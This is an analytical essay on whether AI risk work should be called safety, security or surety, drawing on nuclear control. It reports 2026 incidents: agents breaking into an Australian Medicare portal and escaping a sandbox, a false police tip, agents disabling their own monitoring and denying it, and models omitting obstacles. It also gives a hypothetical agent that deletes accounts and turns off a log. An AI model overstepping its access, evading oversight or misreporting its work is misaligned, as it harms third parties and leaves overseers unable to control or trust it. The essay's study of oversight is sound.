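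Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that people who manage AI risk must pursue both safety and security, however they define them, because an organisation that concentrates on one tends to neglect the other. For example, a company focused on determined attackers might skip a cheap measure because those attackers could get around it, even though it would prevent many accidents. The argument still holds, but one part of the paper is out of date. It lists loss of control under safety and calls such risks "inherently speculative and futuristic in nature". Its doubtful cases involve users who provoke a chatbot for fun and don't include agents that break rules to finish a job.

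*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they change the meaning of established engineering terms. One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In older industries, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays within that limit. According to the paper, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set that limit. The other main example is red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards.

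Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where an official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that a system has met a standard it was never tested against. They document the changes of meaning well. Their weakest point is treating the autonomy of AI models as speculative, a view that events in the summer of 2026 made hard to defend. Yet their definition of safety fits those events better than most. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in a hazardous way, even when the hazard comes from "the system intent itself". This covers an agent that breaks into a website, whether or not one believes that software can have intentions.

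Some writers define the terms without relying mainly on intent. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a European company, distinguishes them by what needs protection, using "safety" for protecting people and "security" for protecting the AI system. The post puts agents that copy themselves out of a company's computers under security, although it describes security as protection from malicious humans.

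*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security to include accountability and protection from "unauthorized use". It argues that anyone who gives an agent a person's permissions must be able to see, audit and control what the agent does with them. This definition is closer to the nuclear idea of control than the others are. However, Cisco sells security products, and the report organises its list of technical threats around 19 possible attacker goals, which is of limited help when there is no attacker.

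### Five cases from 2026

In the best-documented case, from June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, an Australian state. It was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

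After failing to get past access controls at one health agency, the model turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote at least one file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

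Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The breach occurred early on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The company emailed an address the public uses to report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote in the email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but in a public statement later that month it included credentials in its list of what the model had retrieved.

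In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also from October, describes a wider set of unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

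On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but was not satisfied with any explanation.

The fourth case is a trend that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November, a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would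 prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

The last case comes from a company's own tests and caused no known harm. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

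| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Did the owner allow the access? | Did the AI system work as designed? | Who had authority to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | No | No | No, it was meant to use published statistics | OpenAI and Services Australia, but neither knew at the time |
| Claude's false tip to the police | No sign of it | The public may send tips, but not false ones | No | Anthropic, but the incident took two months to detect and report |
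| OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring | No sign of it | Yes for the routine work, no for the change to monitoring | No | OpenAI, with less monitoring to rely on |
| Attackers using AI agents | Yes | No | Largely, from the attacker's point of view | A provider can cut off resold access, but nobody can recall an open model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's unmentioned obstacles | No | Yes | No, it should have reported the obstacle | The user, who might not know that anything was wrong |

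### What the intent test settles

Under the intent test, the attackers in the British warning are clearly a security problem, because they mean harm, choose their targets, and will change their methods when a defence works. The AI system may have no fault, since an open model that writes attack code on request is doing what its user asked. It therefore helps to ask about intent and design separately.

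GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions are just as clearly a safety matter, or a reliability matter if nobody gets hurt. Nobody was trying to deceive the user, and OpenAI reduced the problem much as a manufacturer would correct a defect. How much an omission matters depends on the job. If an agent compiles a holiday rota with a file missing, somebody may have to swap a shift, but if it calculates drug doses with a file missing, a patient could die. Small omissions can have serious consequences, as in the flight from Minot, which began with a change that staff left out of the crews' daily documents.

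The false tip to the Philadelphia police is also a safety failure on this test, since no person is known to have wanted to mislead them. A person who knowingly sent the same tip could have faced a criminal investigation. In either case, the police's defence was to check tips before acting on them.

### When an agent breaks a rule and nobody meant harm

Applied literally, the intent test also makes the Medicare breach a safety failure, because no person intended it. This is a strange result for Services Australia, since an outsider had run commands on its server and read its files without permission. Its cybersecurity staff responded much as they would have to a criminal intruder. They confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' consent to find weaknesses, and began strengthening the portal's defences.

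The rival test, which depends on the direction of the harm, puts the breach in both categories. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, because the harm ran outwards from its system, and a security failure for the Australian government, because the harm ran inwards to its system. Both classifications are correct, because the breach involved two systems with different owners. A nuclear accident may also affect outsiders, but the plant has one operator and usually one national regulator, and the two can agree on which system they are discussing.

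Official responses have combined the vocabularies of safety and security. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and promises to work with Australia on AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". The Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government bodies under Australia's protective security rules, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the planned safety regulator would require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of "misaligned behavior".

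It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and a government inquiry recommended considering changes, including to criminal law. Unauthorised access offences generally apply to people who knew what they were doing. Qi and colleagues describe a related difficulty with liability in the United States, where a company that installed no protective measures could be liable if its model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through anyway, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. In the Medicare case, no user broke through any protections, so OpenAI could not blame an outside attacker.

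There were other such cases in 2026. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a hack by an Australian man's AI assistant after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's analysis, mentions an OpenAI agent that broke out of its isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The firm regards unauthorised access by AI without human intervention as a new category of cyber risk.

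Counting the AI system as an adversary, as Shah and colleagues do for misalignment, could preserve the intent test, but the cases of weakened monitoring show how hard that would be to apply. If an employee disabled an alarm and then lied about it, an investigator would suspect sabotage. But an agent's false denial could be either attempted concealment or an ordinary error about what it had done earlier. OpenAI, which had far more information than any outsider, could not explain the behaviour to its own satisfaction. If classification depended on the agent's motive, officials would have to wait for an explanation that the developer cannot give.

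Leveson argued for a limiter on the centrifuges that would work whatever the source of the command, and that argument is stronger here than it is for human attackers. After its review, Anthropic imposed a similar limit by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A model without a connection cannot send a false tip, whatever led it to write one. OpenAI also tightened its network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. However, tests without live websites are weaker evidence of how a model will behave when it has access to them.

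### Control and insider screening

Nuclear control depends on whether the proper authority allowed an act, which is easier to determine than motive. Services Australia had not given OpenAI's model permission to run commands on its server, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to weaken the monitoring. The fourth nuclear standard covers unauthorised access and actions regardless of motive, so it would apply to similar behaviour around a weapon. On this point, the nuclear categories fit the incidents better than the academic definitions of AI safety and security do.

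However, they do not settle which word to use. As with the propped-open door at a nuclear plant, the US Department of Energy would probably call such a breach a safety matter, while the IAEA's definition could make it a security matter if an agent can act intentionally. The term "surety" covers both, so using it avoids the dispute.

It is also harder to establish which access is authorized on the internet than at a weapons depot, where a fence marks the boundary. If a website is badly configured, even its owner may be unsure what visitors are allowed to access. OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian sites. The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public map that supplies credentials to any browser, and when a model used the map, the bureau's system also returned logs and configuration details. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting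 system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

The agents that weakened monitoring had a different problem with authority, because they treated an instruction to do one thing as permission to do another. A permissive action link avoids this by requiring a code, so nobody has to decide whether an order implies permission. AI developers could do something similar for a few dangerous actions by making an agent wait for a person's specific approval before it changes anything that monitors it. Requiring approval for every action would be impractical, because an agent that asks permission to open each file saves its user very little work.

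The nuclear defences against insiders are also promising for AI. An agent with passwords and access to internal systems is an insider, much like a new member of staff. An AI monitor that reviews the agent's work plays much the same part as the second person under the two-person rule. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, the two may have the same blind spots. Weapon designers typically give two stronglinks different patterns to avoid this kind of shared weakness. The rule that keeps people who know a weapon's weaknesses off the teams that handle it suggests that an agent that maintains a monitoring system should not be one of the agents the system monitors.

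Personnel screening is harder to transfer to AI because it follows the same person for years, whereas a developer may replace a model after a few months. The nearest equivalent is evaluation before release, which is less informative when a model detects that it is being tested. A breach can also happen during the training and evaluation that are supposed to reveal such behaviour, as the Medicare breach did.

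### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no counterpart to the agreed numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation. Khlaaf and Myers West trace such limits to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should not exceed about one in 10,000 per person per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. His design target was one in 100 million. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and a democratic society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

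Many industries set their limits using safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when needed. Level 1, the least demanding, allows failure up to 10% of the time, and level 4 allows it no more than once in 10,000 times. In the weakest of the UK institute's simulated sandboxes, a model escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, so that combination of sandbox and monitor would not reach level 1. The result is weak evidence about a real system, which would have its safeguards on, and no authority has decided which level an AI sandbox needs.

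Counting real incidents does not solve the problem either. Suppose a company reviews two billion agent runs and finds 20 in which an agent broke into somebody's system. That rate, one in 100 million runs, is 100 times lower than the limit of one in a million for a nuclear weapon in an accident. The company has still caused 20 break-ins, because it runs agents on a scale that has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. The review may also have missed some break-ins, and many of the runs may have had no internet connection and so could not have caused one.

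A single limit for AI would make little sense in any case, because the possible harm varies so much. The nuclear limits are extremely strict because one detonation could kill a great many people. Requiring the same odds against a false tip that ends up in a spam folder would be unreasonable. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same point about aviation, where authorities certify a particular type of aircraft against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Limits for AI would therefore have to apply to particular uses, such as controlling a power station, or to particular outcomes, such as giving effective help with a biological weapon. A general-purpose model has too many uses to assess each one separately.

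The comparison also fails because an AI system has no single authorised user. Only the president can order the use of an American nuclear weapon, so everyone who guards one knows who can authorise its use. An AI agent may have to follow its developer's rules, the instructions of the business that deploys it and a customer's requests, while respecting the rights of the owners of the websites it visits. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the authority to set the research task but not to authorise access to the portal. Anyone who downloads an open model can give it orders, and the developer cannot withdraw that power.

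The main difference from nuclear weapons is that parts of an AI system can act on their own. Heat affects a weaklink predictably, and a stronglink does not search for a way around the barrier, whereas the Medicare agent tried one agency and then another until it found a flaw. Engineers can still place physical or software limits around such a system, but they cannot assume that it will run into those limits only by chance. They have to test the limits as they would against an intruder, even when they classify the danger as an accident.

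### Few proposals for AI surety

Few people have proposed "surety" as a single word for safety, security and control in AI, though the failures of the intent test seem to be a reason to want one. Those who want to bring the subjects together mostly use other names. Qi and colleagues write of "AI risk management", and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* keeps the two definitions separate but ends with a call for "unified" risk management. Chang and colleagues put both "safety" and "security" in the title of Cisco's framework but shorten it to "AI Security Framework" in the text.

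The best argument for borrowing "surety" is the working rule behind the word, that a decision about safety, security or control must take account of the other two. A developer who followed that rule would have had to ask whose websites an experimental model might damage, and who could stop it, before giving it live internet access for a test. After an incident, one team could examine the model's training, the flaw in the website and the delay in reporting without first arguing about which kind of failure it was.

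The word "surety" itself has less to recommend it. Few people outside the nuclear programme know it in this sense, and in commerce a surety is someone who guarantees another person's debt. The word could also suggest that AI developers have met nuclear standards, and Khlaaf and Myers West object to "safety case" for borrowing authority in this way. Without agreed limits, a clear line of command or parts that fail predictably, an AI company would find it much easier to adopt the name than the practices behind it.

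## What each label signals to officials

The name of an AI institute can influence which colleagues an official calls, what they agree to publish and which danger comes up first in a meeting, even if the official never reads how the institute defines it. The table compares five labels using cases from the earlier sections. A cell marked "inference" goes beyond what the documents and events in those cases show.

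| Label | Who owns the work | Who joins | What outsiders can read | Dangers that come to mind | Dangers that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Technology, industry or commerce ministries (Britain in 2023, Canada, the first US institute) | Researchers, companies and other countries' institutes (Britain's 2023 plans, the 2024 network) | Research priorities and reviews of evidence (Singapore, the International AI Safety Report) | Accidents, misuse, bias and loss of control (Britain's 2023 founding document) | Attacks on AI systems (the Meta report in which Qi and colleagues counted words) |
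| Security | The same technology ministry in Britain; a defence and security secretariat with a business directorate in France | The Home Office and defence scientists (Britain in 2025) | A research agenda, though some test results go only to allies (Britain) | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime (the British press release) | Bias (Britain), and at first ordinary malfunctions, which the later agenda includes |
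| Standards | The Commerce Department (the US centre) | Industry, defence and intelligence agencies (the centre's six duties) | Guidelines and model assessments, until the assessments stopped in 2026 | "Demonstrable" cyber, biological and chemical risks (the June 2025 press release) | Accidents and loss of control, which that release does not name |
| Measurement | No single owner (the international network) | Nine countries and the EU | Shared advice on how to test models | Unreliable tests (inference) | Any danger a member prefers not to test, such as bias (inference) |
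| Surety | The US defence and energy departments together | The armed services and weapon designers | Policy and accident limits, but not delay times or ways around the protections | Accidental detonation, theft and unauthorised use (the four standards) | Harm from a use that the president has authorised (inference) |

The table can't separate the effect of a label from that of the government that chose it, because ministers, models and priorities often changed along with the name. Ownership changed least. The British institute stayed in the technology department under both its names, and the US centre has stayed in the Commerce Department under all three of its names.

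"Standards" is the hardest of the five to interpret. Carvao (2025) thought the American name shifted the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and found Lutnick's explanation somewhat contradictory. The centre's current name adds "super intelligence". In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, Jason Blazakis explains that optimists associate the idea with great prosperity, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares associate it with human extinction.

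### Whether "security" brings attention and money

Britain may have put "security" in its AI institute's name because the institute was already working with the defence and interior ministries. The press release announcing the new name listed the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory as partners, and those partnerships were probably under way before the announcement. The renaming is therefore weak evidence for the common assumption that the word wins over such ministries.

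In the United States, the subject of the work seems to have mattered more than its name. In late February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute still had "safety" in its name and was facing job cuts, but Axios (2025) reported that its national security work was continuing. Some Republicans, including Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, were resisting attempts to gut the agency.

The clearest case came a year later. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's order on safety testing. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that his administration was about to adopt oversight of the kind it had criticised, because Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House also opposed, for security reasons, Anthropic's plan to give the model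 to 120 companies instead of about 50. The new name of the US institute does not explain the change of policy, since it had dropped "safety" to become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which doesn't mention security either. It probably helped that officials could describe the danger as a threat to national security. A model that gave unreliable medical advice might not have had the same effect.

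The evidence that the word "security" attracts money is weaker. Britain committed its first £100 million before the institute had "security" in its name, and the extra £120 million came 20 months after the renaming, when models were far more capable. The American bill to put "security" in the centre's name would authorise at most $20 million a year, less than a quarter of what the British institute already receives. None of these sums shows that a defence or interior ministry paid for AI testing because of the name.

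Security arguments may also raise money for other things, and an institute that tests models might get little of it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call (2026) that politicians use the idea of an AI race to "unlock" policies that need judging on their own merits, such as faster infrastructure construction, federal purchasing and limits on state laws.

There is still good reason to think labels affect political support. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022. They describe "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy field offers the most favourable politics. AI bills could win support from both parties as long as their sponsors kept them out of fields where the parties already disagreed. Calling AI testing "security" looks like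 the same tactic. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht doubts that this is enough. He thinks AI safety's early policy successes, including the British institute, came from influencing politicians such as Rishi Sunak when they first encountered AI. If he is right, a new name will have less effect on politicians who have already formed an opinion.

### What "safety" suggests to American conservatives

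Axios (2025) reported a week after Vance's speech in Paris that Republicans had once been willing to make safety an important part of the AI discussion, but that innovation, national security and competition now shaped White House thinking. When the US institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, MLex judged that its work would barely change. MLex attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word, which they equated with burdensome regulation.

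Other evidence also links "safety" with content moderation. In March 2025 NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. This is stronger evidence than a commentator's opinion, because a government agency treated "safety" and "fairness" as the same kind of word. A month earlier, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media. He pointed out in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that safety also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

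However, conservatives do not all think alike. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how populists such as Steve Bannon opposed the moratorium and the technology companies that wanted it. Republican senators were less keen on regulation than the vote suggests. A NOTUS reporter who tried to document every member of Congress's position on AI thought the moratorium had become so unpopular that they had almost no choice but to remove it, and that their party still clearly preferred light regulation.

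Concern about extinction, the oldest meaning of "AI safety", divides the parties less clearly. *What Washington Says About AGI* used an AI model to score the public statements of members of Congress. Most of the members most concerned about existential risk were Democrats, but the scores of the rest showed little pattern. The model found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

### What the public thinks of the words

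*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters in which 72% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported mandatory safety testing before release. This equal support suggests that conservative voters do not dislike the word "safety". Support for federal "national-security testing" was 7 points lower among Republicans, at 65%, and 16 points lower among Democrats, at 56%.

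The second question also specified that the federal government would be involved, so the comparison did not test the wording alone. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, and the party figures are based on a few hundred voters each, so part of the nine-point gap between the parties could be chance.

In May 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked 750 Republican voters to choose between quotations from Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Some 71% chose Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe", and 12% chose Sacks's call to "let the private sector cook". The share who wanted the law to require independent "security testing" of the most advanced systems was also 71%. These voters seem comfortable with both "safe" and "security", though some may have chosen a quotation because of who said it.

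*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which researchers vary several features of a policy at once to see which people prefer. In every country people preferred safety to innovation, and political ideology did not affect their support for regulating AI. But the experiment compared safety only with innovation, so it cannot show whether people would have liked "security" more. In the Gallup survey *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, 80% of US adults said they would keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if development slowed. Because the question included both words, the survey also cannot show which one people prefer.

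Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that conservatives were more concerned than liberals that China or another country would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America regulated its own companies, but most of these men still supported a binding international agreement.

### Hostile people, rival states and secrecy

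The best evidence on how security officials rank the dangers of AI comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

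However, these officials also worried about loss of control. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of those who answered put it at 10% or more. With nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a hostile act. They all answered before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they were not reacting to that news. The organisers recruited through professional networks, which probably attracted people who already took AI risks seriously.

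Specialists who call their subject "AI security" also think about misbehaving systems. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The experts judged the most important task to be a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. But they ranked research on AI systems that attack their host computers fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security or monitoring, so they may gain if governments take the advice.

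British campaigners use the word "security" for the danger of losing control of AI altogether. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers supported a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is meant to prevent anyone from developing such systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, but bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

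An AI system that resists control can therefore fit into a security discussion as another adversary, but ordinary malfunctions fit less easily. The four threats that American practitioners chose most often did not include ordinary malfunctions, although many practitioners wrote in open answers that current models make errors and need human oversight.

"National security" probably narrows attention more than "security" alone. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used AI models to sort policy documents into categories. Their classifications differed mainly over which documents belonged under "national security" and which under "safety and security". Both categories include cyberattacks, but the instructions for "national security" emphasise hostile states, critical infrastructure and technological independence, while those for "safety and security" emphasise testing, audits,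 incident reports and accountability. Because researchers wrote these instructions, the wording is evidence of how analysts understand the phrases, not of how officials react to them.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the strongest accusation against the phrase. It argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival, and the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible. As evidence, it quotes advice that OpenAI, Google and Amazon gave the US government. The argument describes 2025 well, but a year later, in the response to Mythos, worries about national security brought testing back.

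Secrecy has increased in at least one American case. Trump's June 2026 order on testing directs a small group of national security bodies to create a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order does not publicly define the "covered frontier models" that meet the threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which models the government considers dangerous, or whether the threshold is sensible.

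Other cases suggest that secrecy depends mainly on the subject. Canada's institute, which still has "safety" in its name, withholds sensitive details of its tests. The British institute has published a great deal since it became the AI Security Institute. The US centre's reports stopped while its name contained "standards".

### The missing experiment on officials

No published experiment appears to have compared how officials react to the same AI risk when it is called "safety" and when it is called "security". The closest, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and those sent to a control group only described the organisation sending them. The researchers also varied whether the email emphasised technological competition or ethics, then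 counted who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control group, and expert information raised it by 28%. The choice between competition and ethics made no difference, which surprised the researchers (LSE, 2024). Competition is close to what many Americans now mean by national security, and ethics covers part of what "safety" came to include, so this result is some evidence that labels don't have a large effect. But the experiment took place before the renamings, and clicking on a link is a much less serious decision for an official than funding an institute or classifying a report.

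Direct accounts from officials are also scarce. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2% of those they invited, in late 2021 and early 2022. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes first meetings with British parliamentarians and their staff on behalf of ControlAI. She noticed little difference between parties. Several MPs and staff members had told the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did, so people who work in politics can be wrong about which words their colleagues will accept. The statement also mentioned "national and global security", and the group did not test a version without that phrase, so it is unclear how much it helped.

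A proper test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give each official one of two memos that differed only in the label, then ask whom they would forward it to, whether they would classify it and which danger they would address first. Finding enough officials would be harder. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 15 percentage points takes about 180 people in each group. The American survey of practitioners invited 350 people and got 111 complete answers. With two groups of 55, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

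### One incident in three briefings

Suppose a government department asks an AI agent to list staff accounts that nobody has used for a year. The agent goes beyond its instructions. It finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to delete 40 accounts, including one that runs the overnight payments to care homes. It also turns off a log that was slowing it down.

A civil servant could describe the incident to a senior official in three ways, all of them accurate:

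- Safety: "An AI system made a mistake and deleted 40 accounts, including one that handles payments."
- Security: "An AI agent used an administrator's password without permission, deleted accounts and disabled a log."
- Surety: "An AI agent did things that nobody with authority had ordered, and we don't know whether we could have stopped it."

| | Safety briefing | Security briefing | Surety briefing |
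|---|---|---|---|
| What does the official ask about the cause? | Did the agent misunderstand the task, and why did testing not reveal this? | Did an outsider plant instructions, and has any data left the network? | Who may order a deletion, and how does the agent check that they have? |
| What needs doing first? | Can we restore the accounts and pay the care homes? | Can we disconnect the agent, change the password and preserve the evidence? | Who can stop the agent, how quickly, and what else would stop with it? |
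| Who needs to know? | Which other departments use this agent? | Who can close the gap, and can we keep it quiet until they do? | What should we tell all users, and what only those who can close the gap? |
| What would prevent a repeat? | Do we need clearer instructions and better tests? | Do we need tighter permissions and monitoring? | Should a person approve every deletion, and would that delay payments? |

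An official who received only the safety briefing might restore the accounts by lunchtime but leave the password in the file, where a thief or another agent could find it, and might never ask whether someone had hidden instructions in a document the agent read. With only the security briefing, the department might spend two days searching for an intruder while the care homes waited for their money.

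The surety briefing covers both problems and adds the question of authority, but it takes longer to answer and needs someone responsible for both the network and the payments. In many departments, different people probably handle each. Officials could ask the same questions without knowing the word "surety", and using plain words would avoid having to explain it.

Some of the questions may not have answers yet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight percent said it depended entirely on how the operators had set the system up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. Respondents also said that no institution had a procedure for acting on a warning that people were losing control.

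The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted proposed two remedies that would help here: detailed rules on what agents may do, which they ranked third for importance, and incident response plans, which they ranked third for cost-effectiveness. With both in place, the department would have decided who could authorise a deletion, and who could switch off the agent, before giving it access to the accounts.
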